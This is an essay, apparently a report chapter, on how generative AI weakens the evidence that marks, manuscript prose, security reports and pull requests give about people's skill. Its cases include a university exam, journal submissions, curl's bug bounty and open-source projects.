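Defenders of the class pointed out that a supervised exam is more stressful, that the final may have been harder, and that students with near-perfect marks could only go down. Topaz and Bahl, who analysed the published scores, agree that the averages can't settle the argument. They looked at whether students who did better on the midterm also did better on the final. A harder or more stressful final should lower everyone's marks but keep students in roughly the same order, giving a correlation of 0.4 to 0.7, but the actual correlation was 0.06.

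Chance could produce a low correlation in a class of 59, so the researchers shuffled the final marks among the students 100,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles the correlation fell between −0.25 and +0.26, and the real class's correlation was well inside that range. In simulated classes with a link as strong as the innocent explanations predict, the test detected it more than 90% of the time. The test usually misses a weak link, so one may exist.

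To give the innocent explanation its best chance, they then made the simulated final hard enough to reproduce both averages. No simulated class resembled the real one unless luck accounted for more than half of the variation in exam scores.

This is strong evidence that the midterm didn't rank students in the same order as the final, but it doesn't show why. In simulations where the final tested entirely different knowledge, up to 41% of classes matched the Brown pattern without any cheating. Topaz and Bahl know of no report that the final covered different material, but the scores alone can't rule it out. Students copying from each other would also produce the same pattern as students copying from ChatGPT.

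The scores also don't show how many students cheated. Topaz and Bahl fitted a model that treats the class as a mix of linked and unlinked pairs of marks, and the best fit was 96.5% unlinked. When they fitted the same model to simulated classes with no cheating, the average unlinked share ranged from 16% to 85%, depending on how the exams differed. They therefore decline to use the 96.5% as an estimate of the number of cheaters.

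The scores are even weaker evidence about any one student. An honest student can do badly on the final because of illness or panic, and someone who copied every answer can do well. Brown's academic code committee wanted evidence about individuals before punishing anyone, and Topaz and Bahl think that was the right standard. Meeting it requires evidence more like what Purdue's staff had, a record of how each student produced the work.

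Serrano voided the midterm for everyone and made the final count for 80% of the grade. This dealt with the failed assessment without requiring proof against any student. It also fits Dawson and colleagues' view that withholding credit needn't imply bad character. But students who had written their own midterms lost marks they had earned.

### Less information and less learning

AI can do harm by making marks less informative about students and by leaving students knowing less. Either can happen without the other. If Ines polishes her history essay with AI, her mark becomes less informative about her English, but she may have learned as much history as before. If a student lets a chatbot solve every practice problem for a course graded entirely by proctored exam, the final mark will be accurate, but it will probably be low because the student has learned less.

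In a randomised trial at a Turkish high school, Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly 1,000 students to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints, or with no AI, and then tested them all without AI. Students who used the ordinary chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than those without AI but exam grades 17% lower, so they had learned less despite their better practice grades.

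The hint-giving version raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. A teacher who looked only at practice grades would still have overestimated these students, even though the tool hadn't damaged their learning. Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial can't show what they remembered months later.

How students use AI seems to matter outside the classroom too. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao treated solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick fixes as a possible sign of AI help. After ChatGPT's release, people who showed more of this pattern improved slightly more slowly, losing about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear link among those who had qualified for supervised in-person contests that ban AI.

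These are correlations within an elite group of contestants. But they suggest that a polished practice record can come from someone who is learning with the tool or from someone who has stopped practising, and that assessors can't tell which from the record alone.

Chirikov's data show no sign of learning loss. Grades stayed level in exposed courses graded mostly by exams, where they should have fallen if students were learning much less. But the estimate is imprecise, and lecturers who adjust marks to the class average would hide a general decline.

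Supervised exams make grades informative again, but they help students learn only by giving them a reason to practise. Tools that give hints may protect learning while still inflating homework marks. Before choosing a remedy, a university needs to know whether it is trying to fix uninformative grades or lost learning.

### Changing the task instead of the rules

Most universities began with rules. Some mark each assignment red, amber or green for AI use, and others ask students to declare what they used. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) call these discursive changes, which work only if students understand and obey them. Structural changes alter the task so that it yields good evidence whether or not students follow instructions.

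*Universities' AI safeguards promote 'enforcement illusion'*, in Times Higher Education, reports the argument that schemes which only tell students how much AI they may use create an "enforcement illusion". Police and cameras enforce a real traffic light, but nothing enforces an amber label on an essay. On this view, the biggest problem is that universities can't reliably check whether students complied. AI detectors struggle most with lightly edited text, which an amber rule tends to allow. The admissions programme that asked applicants to sign a promise had no way to enforce it either.

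Of the 55 university policy documents that Ansari collected, 4 ban AI by default. Of the 23 that take a position on AI detectors, 16 reject them. Disclosure of AI use is the main approach in 17 of the 55 and assessment redesign in only 7, though many others combine several approaches.

In *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* (2026), the sociologist Mark Carrigan argues that Corbin and colleagues overstate their case. He says most students want to learn and to follow the rules, so a clear statement of what is allowed helps them. In his view, clear rules also make it easier to talk about AI and allow universities to target misconduct more precisely. These are good reasons to have rules, but a marker still can't tell whether a student followed them, so the mark remains as uncertain as before.

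Corbin and colleagues' stronger argument is that drafting traffic-light rules for AI use takes time away from redesigning assessments. Carrigan replies that redesign will take years in underfunded universities, and that employers could lose trust in degrees before it is finished.

Some redesigns also protect less than they seem to. Duke Kunshan University's teaching centre suggests asking students to justify their decisions, submit annotated drafts, or draw on their own experience, but a student can ask an AI for all of these. Ansari distinguishes between design that adds temporary friction and design that provides assurance. Many of these suggestions seem to add friction, as do the graph problems on ALEKS. Rismanchian and colleagues recommend such formats as cheaper than supervision, but warn that AI systems able to read images and control a browser will keep changing which problems AI can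 solve.

### Supervised exams and oral questioning

Universities are returning to proctored exams, which provide assurance that the work is the student's own. At Princeton, scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to student newspaper figures that Topaz and Bahl cite. Other universities have students explain their submitted work to an examiner. Oral checks or checks on how students worked appear in 21 of Ansari's 55 documents.

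Oral questioning works because the examiner sees the student think without the tool. Ines could explain why Peel's tariff cuts of 1842 weaken the case that the famine caused the repeal of the Corn Laws, while Callum would struggle to defend citing a million deaths as a cause when most of them came after the repeal. Questioning can also reveal which of a tool's suggestions a student understood. But an oral exam may bring back the unfairness that polishing removed. If Ines speaks English as haltingly as she writes it, an examiner may again judge her reasoning by her English.

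The most common objection is workload. Fifteen minutes with each of the 584 students in the Purdue course would take 146 hours, while three staff spent 24 hours reviewing Argus's results. Carrigan, who ran a large master's programme, doubts that universities can assess how students work, rather than what they hand in, without small classes and stable relationships between teachers and students. Large courses have to assess how students work through digital platforms, which brings back the security problem. Rismanchian and colleagues add that proctoring costs fall hardest on poorer institutions.

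One reply is that a university doesn't have to supervise every assessment. The University of Sydney sorts assessments into a secure lane, where staff control the conditions, and an open lane, where students may use AI freely. Ansari's review supports unaided testing as one lane within a degree, not as a general return to exams. A few secure assessments at important points can support the claim that a graduate has certain skills, and staff can use open work for teaching. Corbin and colleagues warn that labelling an assignment "open" changes nothing by itself, because the task still has to show something worth knowing when AI is available.

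Exams also make some students anxious, and a mark that reflects anxiety is invalid for the same reason as one that reflects grammar. The effect appears to be modest. Topaz and Bahl cite a synthesis of 562 studies in which test anxiety had a correlation of −0.29 with results in aptitude and achievement tests, accounting for about 8% of the variation in scores. That figure compares anxious students with calm ones, so it is little evidence of what happens when a whole class loses its take-home exam.

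When two online courses introduced webcam proctoring, average marks fell by 14 points in one and 19 in the other. The drop reflects both the stress of being watched and whatever cheating the cameras prevented. Spreading supervised work over several shorter sittings would at least reduce the effect of one bad day.

The hardest objection to answer is Gui's point about timed essays, that supervision narrows what a course can assess. Chirikov extends it to software projects and empirical studies, which also need sustained work. The Purdue results hint at the same problem. The Argus score correlated at about −0.52 with each of the two 2026 midterms, which required students to write a lot of code, but only −0.31 with the final, which had shorter and simpler questions. An exam that is easy to supervise and mark may therefore miss some of the skill that AI use has weakened.

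Universities can keep setting longer tasks as open assignments, provided they are honest about what the marks mean. Most transcripts make that difficult because they combine marks for aided and unaided work into a single grade.

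## Scientific manuscripts and the link between prose and quality

Journal editors can't watch scientists do their research the way a university can watch students take an exam. Editors and reviewers, the outside experts who advise them, work mostly from the manuscript, and they receive far more manuscripts than they can check closely. One shortcut is to look at the writing, because a precise explanation of a difficult result in the abstract suggests that the authors understand it.

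Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this shortcut still works. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. Their sources were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

### How the study measured AI use, complexity and quality

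To infer AI use, Kusumegi and colleagues took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They then estimated how much of each later abstract resembled the rewrites, and counted it as AI-assisted if the share passed a threshold. The detector was trained on human abstracts that an AI had reworded, which is close to heavy polishing, and it can't distinguish polished abstracts from ones an AI wrote entirely.

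They measured the complexity of the prose with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. The invented sentence "We tested the drug on mice and it slowed the growth of tumours" has 13 words and 15 syllables, and scores 96. A tool might turn it into "Administration of the compound attenuated tumour progression in murine models", which has only 10 words but 24 syllables, and scores −6. The finding is the same and the sentence is shorter, so the whole drop comes from longer words. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign of the score, so in their version a higher number means more complex prose.

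The researchers measured quality by whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

### A relationship that changed direction

In all three repositories, AI-assisted abstracts were more complex than those with no detected AI help. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published if they had no detected AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal when they measured syllables per word, clauses built on "-ing" verbs, or promotional language, and it held after they adjusted for field and month of posting.

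The publication measure counts many good papers as failures, because a preprint posted in spring 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers scored every paper at about the same stage. The pattern was the same, so the short time for peer review can't fully explain it.

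A reversal of the link between complex prose and quality is a stronger finding than its disappearance. If AI tools gave everyone equally complex prose, or distributed it at random, complexity would no longer predict quality. For the relationship to turn negative, weaker papers must end up with more complex prose than stronger ones. Cowgill and colleagues thought such a reversal would be rare for pitches.

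An editor who knew which papers were AI-assisted could still treat elaborate prose in them as a warning. An editor who didn't know would see two opposite relationships between prose and quality that partly cancel out. The warning could also be weak. With the variances from Cowgill and colleagues' worked example and a covariance of −1.2 between skill and the boost from AI, the assessor should count polish against the writer, but polish reduces the uncertainty about skill by only 2.5%, compared with 50% before AI.

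### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly tested a simpler claim, that papers with a lot of AI text do worse. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), by four members of a task force at the management journal *Organization Science*, examined the journal's submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. It used the detector Pangram to give each abstract an AI score from 0 to 100%. The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

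| AI score of abstract | 0–15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Average reading ease, in standard deviations | 0.04 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −1.27 |
| Rejected without review | 44% | 39% | 57% | 70% |
| Invited to revise | 11.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

The 15–30% column is the closest to polishing, and those papers did at least as well as papers with little or no AI text. Papers above 30%, where the tool probably wrote much of the abstract, did worse.

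Gartenberg and colleagues use the same Flesch formula as Kusumegi and colleagues but interpret it the opposite way, treating a low score as bad writing. Editors at this journal seem to agree. Among papers with equal AI scores, those with abstracts one standard deviation easier to read were 2.3 points less likely to be rejected without review. Even among papers with little AI text, those that survived were slightly easier to read than average.

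At this journal, complex prose counts against a paper whoever wrote it, so it was not a favourable signal that AI could reverse. Management editors may have different tastes from the reviewers of physics or biology papers, but complex prose was probably never a sign of good science everywhere.

Machine-learning conferences show the same gap between AI-heavy papers and the rest. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that reviewers who wrote their own reports for ICLR in 2024 and 2025 gave AI-assisted papers an average score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. Pangram, which sells the detector, reports that submissions to ICLR 2026 also scored lower the more AI text they contained. Neither comparison tests whether the link between complex writing and quality reverses among AI-assisted papers, so that central result from 2023 and 2024 still needs a direct replication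 with newer models.

### Why AI-assisted papers do worse

The simplest explanation is that weaker researchers, or researchers with weaker papers, rely more on AI. The appendix to *More Versus Better* tests this. Among first authors with at least two submissions, going from no AI text to all AI text went with a 25 percentage point higher chance of rejection without review. Comparing papers by the same author reduced the gap to 5.5 points, with an uncertainty range of about −6 to +17. But the same author's abstracts were about one standard deviation harder to read when AI had written them.

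This suggests how the reversal could arise. AI makes everyone's prose more complex, while most of the extra rejections are due to which authors choose to use it heavily. "AI-assisted" covers everything from a reworded sentence to a generated abstract, so within that group an abstract's complexity may mainly reflect how much of it AI wrote.

Detectors add to the effect. Kusumegi and colleagues say that theirs almost certainly misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. Those careful users then count as unassisted, so the AI-assisted group contains a larger share of people who left the tool's words unchanged. The detector also produces false positives. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) rebuilt it and found that it flagged some preprints from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

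The admissions officers seem to have recognised AI prose and marked it down, but a randomised trial offers some evidence that scientific reviewers do not. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 45 published computer-science papers and used AI to generate a second abstract for each. Participants with relevant expertise edited either the human or the AI abstract for an imaginary conference. Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing whether AI or a human had written the original, and the source made no difference to their decisions.

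That is what we would expect if editors reject AI-heavy papers because of the research and not the style. But the reviewers judged only abstracts, and a reader who tolerates AI phrasing for 200 words may lose patience over thirty pages. Gartenberg and colleagues think their editors were unlikely to have spotted the AI text. This is plausible for 2023 but less so for 2026, when most people who read manuscripts for a living have seen a lot of it.

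### How authors revise AI drafts

Whether assessors can learn anything about an author from a polished manuscript depends partly on what the author changed in the AI's version. In Hazra and colleagues' trial, authors who didn't know an abstract's source made fewer changes to AI abstracts than to human ones, often because they found the AI versions more readable. The number of edits correlated with reviewers' decisions, and careful stylistic changes to abstracts that authors knew were AI-generated improved the chance of acceptance.

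*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the keystrokes from 869 of these editing sessions. Before editing, the AI abstracts had better-built sentences, with clearer subjects and verbs, but the human abstracts connected their sentences better. These differences remained after an average of about 300 edits per session.

Telling the more expert authors, those with at least a master's degree, that an abstract came from an AI shifted their editing toward surface changes. The share of their editing that restructured the text fell by 16 percentage points, while the share spent swapping words and phrases rose by 19 points.

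Reviewers can therefore now infer little from well-made sentences about how hard the author thought about them. The links between sentences may be a better guide for now, since AI was weaker at these and human editors didn't fix the weakness. This evidence comes from 45 pairs of abstracts, and newer models could easily close the gap.

### Authors writing in a second language

English fluency is construct-irrelevant variance in a judgement of research, so polish can also remove a barrier for scientists who learned English as adults.

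Kusumegi and colleagues found large gains in output. After their first detected use of AI, researchers posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar researchers who hadn't adopted it. They guessed who was likely to be a native speaker from names and institutions:

| Gain in preprints posted | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 38% | 89% | 89% |
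| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 24% | 40% | 46% |

Renault and colleagues have a serious objection to these figures. The study dates adoption to the first month in which the detector flags one of an author's abstracts. Suppose it flags each paper with probability *p*, whatever the author does. The chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

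With *p* at 0.2, that is 20% for a month with one paper and 49% for a month with three. Busy months are therefore more likely to look like the moment of adoption. The month just before adoption must contain no flagged paper, which makes it quieter than usual. If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with average μ, the month before adoption averages μ(1 − p) papers and later months average μ. Output appears to rise by

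1/(1 − p) − 1

This is 25% when *p* is 0.2 and 43% when it is 0.3, for an author whose habits never changed.

Renault and colleagues then checked whether this happens with real arXiv papers. Their reconstruction of the original analysis gave an output gain of about 43%, compared with about 35% when they flagged papers at random and about 45% when they flagged papers whose abstracts contain "data", "paper" or "find". They conclude only that this design can't show an effect of AI on output, not that there is none.

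The objection may also apply to the comparison between groups. Authors who write in a second language probably use AI more, so the detector flags more of their papers, and the formula gives a larger false gain to anyone with a higher *p*. If the detector flagged 15% of one group's papers and 35% of another's, the false gains would be 18% and 54%. The objection doesn't apply to the reversal in complexity, because that result doesn't depend on when anyone adopted AI.

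Other evidence on access is mixed. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied 69,209 published papers in health informatics. The AI-assisted papers more often had first authors based outside English-speaking countries, and they received as many early citations as the rest. But all of the papers had passed peer review, so the study provides no evidence about rejected manuscripts.

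At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review, and AI text did not shrink that gap. If clumsy English caused much of the gap, AI should have helped. Either the cause lies elsewhere, such as in the choice of topic or the framing of the theory, or heavy AI prose replaced one kind of off-putting English with another. AI text raised the chance of rejection after review for other teams but not for these teams, which is a small point in its favour.

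The two findings can both be right, because AI may help scientists finish and submit more papers without making any one paper more likely to get into a selective journal. In the experiment on pitches, ChatGPT made writers outside English-speaking countries easier to judge. Scientists in those countries might benefit in the same way, but none of these manuscript studies measures that.

### Names and institutions as a substitute

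Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers who can't trust the prose will look at who wrote the paper and where they work, which would undo some of the benefit for outsiders. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) summarises studies in which reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous researchers and leading universities, though the size of the bias varied between fields. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which an author's prominence changed how peers rated the work.

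The usual remedy is to hide authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post a preprint under their own names before review begins. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) uses these preprints to separate conference papers whose authors a reviewer could look up from those whose authors stayed hidden.

All of this is evidence that the bias existed before ChatGPT, not that it has grown since. On Freelancer.com, researchers could measure how the value of a good reputation rose as the value of proposals fell. A similar before-and-after measurement for journals would settle whether the worry about status is justified.

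### AI reviewers

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI could help with reviewing by checking methods and claims instead of style. Many reviewers already use it, with or without permission. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were almost entirely AI-generated. In a sample of 18,000 reviews, half human and half AI, the average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones.

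Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviewing raises scores without keeping papers in the right order. Reviewers who used AI scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference between those two gaps disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the papers, which suggests that AI wasn't favouring AI prose. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. When Sharma and colleagues had models write entire reviews, the scores were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. Earlier work cited in *Who Pays for Open Review?* found that AI reviewers track quality to some extent but compress the scores and favour polished text, which makes them poorly suited to finding weak research under good prose.

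AI reviewers also respond to status. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), adding one sentence saying that a paper came from a world-leading lab raised its score by about 0.25 points. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), revealing a manuscript's authorship to an AI reviewer lowered the rate at which it recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. Authors at less prestigious institutions also got lower quality scores for identical work. An editor can at least remove the names before giving a manuscript to a model, and a model without web access can't look up the preprint.

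Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier and had them give an overall verdict. They provide little evidence of how well a current system would do a narrower job, such as rerunning an analysis.

### Checking the work itself

*Organization Science* has so far relied on more human reading to replace prose as a sign of quality. It increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, while submissions rose by 42%. Very few of the papers it has published have much AI text in their abstracts. The editors are volunteers, and Gartenberg and colleagues doubt they can keep this up.

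Conference organisers have looked for easier checks. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and ran software over their reference lists to find papers that don't exist. The software raised many false alarms, for example over titles that authors had translated into English, so the organisers rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had looked at it. An invented reference is much better evidence of carelessness than an elaborate sentence, because it proves that nobody checked that line. The check catches only careless authors, though, so a weak study with real references passes.

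Long and varied reference lists, which can suggest that an author knows the field, are also easier to produce now. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting AI, authors cited 12% more books and chose newer and less famous papers. Feng and colleagues also found longer and more varied lists, but warn that a broad bibliography doesn't prove that anyone has thought harder.

NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, went further in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs accept that a careful author might let AI rephrase ideas and then verify every line, but they argue that a reader of the finished paper can't tell whether the author took that care. They rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18%), mostly based on Pangram scores. To check that the detector tolerated permitted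 edits, they ran it on copy-edited passages from ten old papers, and it flagged none. But a detector that wrongly flags one in ten such passages would still pass this test about a third of the time.

Another 123 submissions had high scores that the chairs considered strong but not decisive evidence. Their authors could appeal by sending a version history with a draft from before they used AI, the version straight after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The Purdue programming course had a similar record, but Purdue's server saved the drafts automatically. Even an honest scientist who pasted paragraphs into a chatbot and kept only the final file would have no version history to send.

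## Security reports to curl and a programming test for job applicants

An editor who no longer trusts a manuscript's prose has to check the research, which can take weeks. Software maintainers, who look after a program and decide which changes go into it, can check a reported flaw more easily because they can read the code and often run it.

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, with about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, game consoles and much else. Its code is public, so anyone can search it for mistakes. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which means that it paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Reports came in through HackerOne, a company that hosts such schemes, and rewards went from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one.

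### When bad reports looked bad

In January 2024 Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the project had received 415 reports since its bug bounty began. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs. The other 66% were useless but had never been much of a problem. Many came from "luck seekers" who ran a basic scanner over the code and sent in whatever turned up, and the team could recognise and close these as quickly as spam.

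Chatbots made useless reports harder to recognise. In December 2023 someone reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The detailed report was in proper English and included a proposed fix, and its author had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Within 19 minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the flaw, which did not exist. He spent part of the day asking questions and getting invented answers before he closed the report.

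Stenberg didn't want to reject reports just because they sounded like AI. Some reporters use AI to translate or improve their wording, and he saw nothing wrong with that. But he expected that maintainers would learn to dismiss anything that sounded machine-made, and that this would hurt honest reporters who needed help with English.

### The fall in 2025

In *Death by a thousand slops*, written in July 2025, Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's reports as AI slop, meaning careless machine-made content. About 5% described real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15%.

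The recognisable slop explains little of that fall. If the team had thrown it out unread, only about 6% of the remaining reports would have described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected AI had misled many of the other reporters too, and that they had hidden their use of it better. He also thought earlier reporters might already have found the easy flaws.

Three or four people looked at each security report, usually for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. At half an hour each, the team spent roughly 10 hours per real vulnerability when one report in six was real, and roughly 35 hours when one in twenty was. Some team members had only three hours a week for curl.

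Some reports included false evidence. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described a report from May 2025. The report included fake output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs, and attributed the problem to a function that did not exist in curl.

Stenberg tried several remedies that year. The developer Willison (2025) quotes Stenberg's announcement that reporters must say whether they had used AI, and that the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. According to Brockmeier, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting they had used AI. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account, but public shaming worked a little.

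Stenberg also told the audience that he recognised AI reports because they were too polite and too long, put every paragraph into three bullet points, and were written in perfect English. Good English had helped a false report pass as a careful one two years earlier, but by 2026 it had become a reason for suspicion, as it had for some admissions officers.

### The end of the payments

The curl bug bounty closed on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) says he wanted to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies". He also complains that reporters twisted whatever they found into something critical and rarely helped to fix it.

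People had suggested charging a fee to submit a report and refunding it if the report was sound. This would work like Spence's costly signal, because the fee would cost more, on average, to people whose reports were usually wrong. Suppose the reward is $500, the fee is *F*, and a reporter has a chance *p* of being right. Sending the report pays off on average if

500p > F(1 − p)

A reporter with a one-in-twenty chance of being right would expect to gain from reporting only if the fee were below about $26. With a one-in-six chance, the limit is $100. A $50 fee would keep out the careless reporter and admit the better one, if both knew their chances. A reporter who believes a chatbot's claim to be 90% sure would pay up to $4,500. Stenberg thinks many senders of slop sincerely believe they are helping, so a fee might not deter them. His own objections were that international payments and refunds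 are a burden, and that a fee would shut out some people who had found real flaws.

Stenberg suspected money explained much of the trouble, but the evidence is mixed. Over the previous year, reports to curl had risen sharply, while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member said their project had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase.

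When curl stopped paying, it also left HackerOne and took reports on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake. GitHub had no way to publish invalid reports, label slop or let the team discuss a report without the reporter seeing. The flood of reports had ended by late February, though he couldn't tell whether the cause was the end of the rewards or the move. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without the rewards.

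### Better reports and more work

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. He reported that submissions had risen again, to about double the 2025 rate, and that nearly all of them involved AI. The share describing real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%.

| Reports to curl | Real vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
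| 2025 | below 5% | not published | not published |
| 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% | about 42% |
| One scan by Anthropic, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

By this measure, the AI-assisted reports of 2026 are better than the ones people wrote before chatbots. More than half describe something that needs fixing, compared with a third in the early years of the bounty.

Ending the payments probably drove some bad reports away, which alone would raise the share of good ones. But if volume doubled while the share of real reports at least tripled, the team was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities each week, and removing a reward can't produce that. Better tools are a likelier explanation. Stenberg's friends on more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same change. The poll was informal, but it is unlikely that all those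 projects had just changed their payments.

Skilled people had been getting good results from AI well before then. Stenberg dates the first accurate AI-assisted report to August 2025, from a Google team. A month later the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser, and curl merged about 50 fixes from it. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg noted that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, and that two of the week's six reports were slop. Curl was now receiving both good and bad AI reports, and fluent prose no longer distinguished them.

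Part of what curl lost in 2025 was temporary. The quality of a report's writing still doesn't indicate the quality of its content, because all the reports are now well written. But the content improved until the team could take almost every report seriously.

The curl team now benefits from the reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the flaw. Stenberg says that making one used to be a hard part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". In Spence's theory, a signal that becomes this easy to produce should stop being informative. A reproducer remains useful however little effort went into it, because the team can run it and see whether curl fails. The debugger output of May 2025 was only text, which the team had to take on trust.

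Severity is harder to check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scans important open-source projects for flaws, and in November 2026 it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg and colleagues accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four. One of the rejected reports proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The 11% acceptance rate comes from a single batch, and it would have been higher under the looser standard curl used until recently. Stenberg says AI reports are accurate but "much too wordy", and that they too often label bugs as vulnerabilities. He prefers a report that opens with a short explanation of the problem written by a person.

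The improvement has brought more work. Stenberg wrote in another weekly email that a report arrived every 20 hours on average in April. That makes about eight a week, or 15 hours of combined reading if three or four people each spend half an hour on every report, as before. Each real vulnerability also needs a fix and a public notice. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg, nearly as many as in the almost seven years when it paid people for finding them.

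Since 26 October 2026 curl has asked people to report minor and moderate vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw. Stenberg accepts that risk because over 90% of reports fall below the "high" grade and reporters almost never understate a problem.

### Outside contributors at Ghostty and tldraw

curl has had less trouble with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, because about 200 automatic checks run on each one before a person looks at it. Other maintainers have found that passing the tests isn't enough.

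Steve Ruiz runs tldraw, a company that makes drawing software for websites. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) describes pull requests that looked good, were formally correct and passed the tests. The clues were in how the contributors behaved. They ignored the project's template, made changes implausibly close together, failed to sign the required legal agreement, and had sent dozens of similar requests to other projects.

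Then some contributions arrived to fix bugs that didn't exist, and Ruiz traced these to tldraw's own public task list. Ruiz had been writing ideas down in a few words and having Claude expand each one into a full task description. When a note was too vague, Claude invented a bug or a bad solution. Ruiz's old notes had been so rough that outsiders ignored them, but the new ones read like careful research, and outsiders' AI tools acted on them. The contributors were the assessors in this case, and the polish had removed the signs that the maintainer hadn't thought a task through.

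In January 2026 tldraw began to close outside pull requests automatically, partly for economic reasons. Ruiz argues that reading strangers' code was worth the trouble when code was hard to write and poor work was easy to spot. Ruiz can now produce the code with AI as easily as a stranger can, and knows the project better. Outsiders can still report bugs and discuss designs, so tldraw looks for evidence that someone understands a problem and cares about it.

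The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, still accept outside code but want to talk with contributors first. In January 2026 Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, wrote that AI had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that once limited careless contributions (mitchellh, 2026). Outsiders may now submit AI-generated code only for a task the maintainers have already accepted. First-time contributors must also ask a maintainer, in their own words, to vouch for them. A maintainer can read a one-paragraph request far faster than a patch, and can tell from it whether the person knows what they want to change and why.

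An AI can write the paragraph, so the rule also depends on punishment. Under Ghostty's *AI POLICY*, people who submit obvious slop go on a public list that blocks them from contributing and that other projects may use. Maintainers are exempt because they have "proven themselves trustworthy".

| Project | What it relies on | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Checking the claim itself | Maintainers, who have to read everything |
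| Ghostty | Prior approval, and a maintainer's trust in the person | Newcomers with no record, and people who need help writing English |
| tldraw | Discussion with outsiders, and code from its own team | Skilled outsiders who would have written good code |

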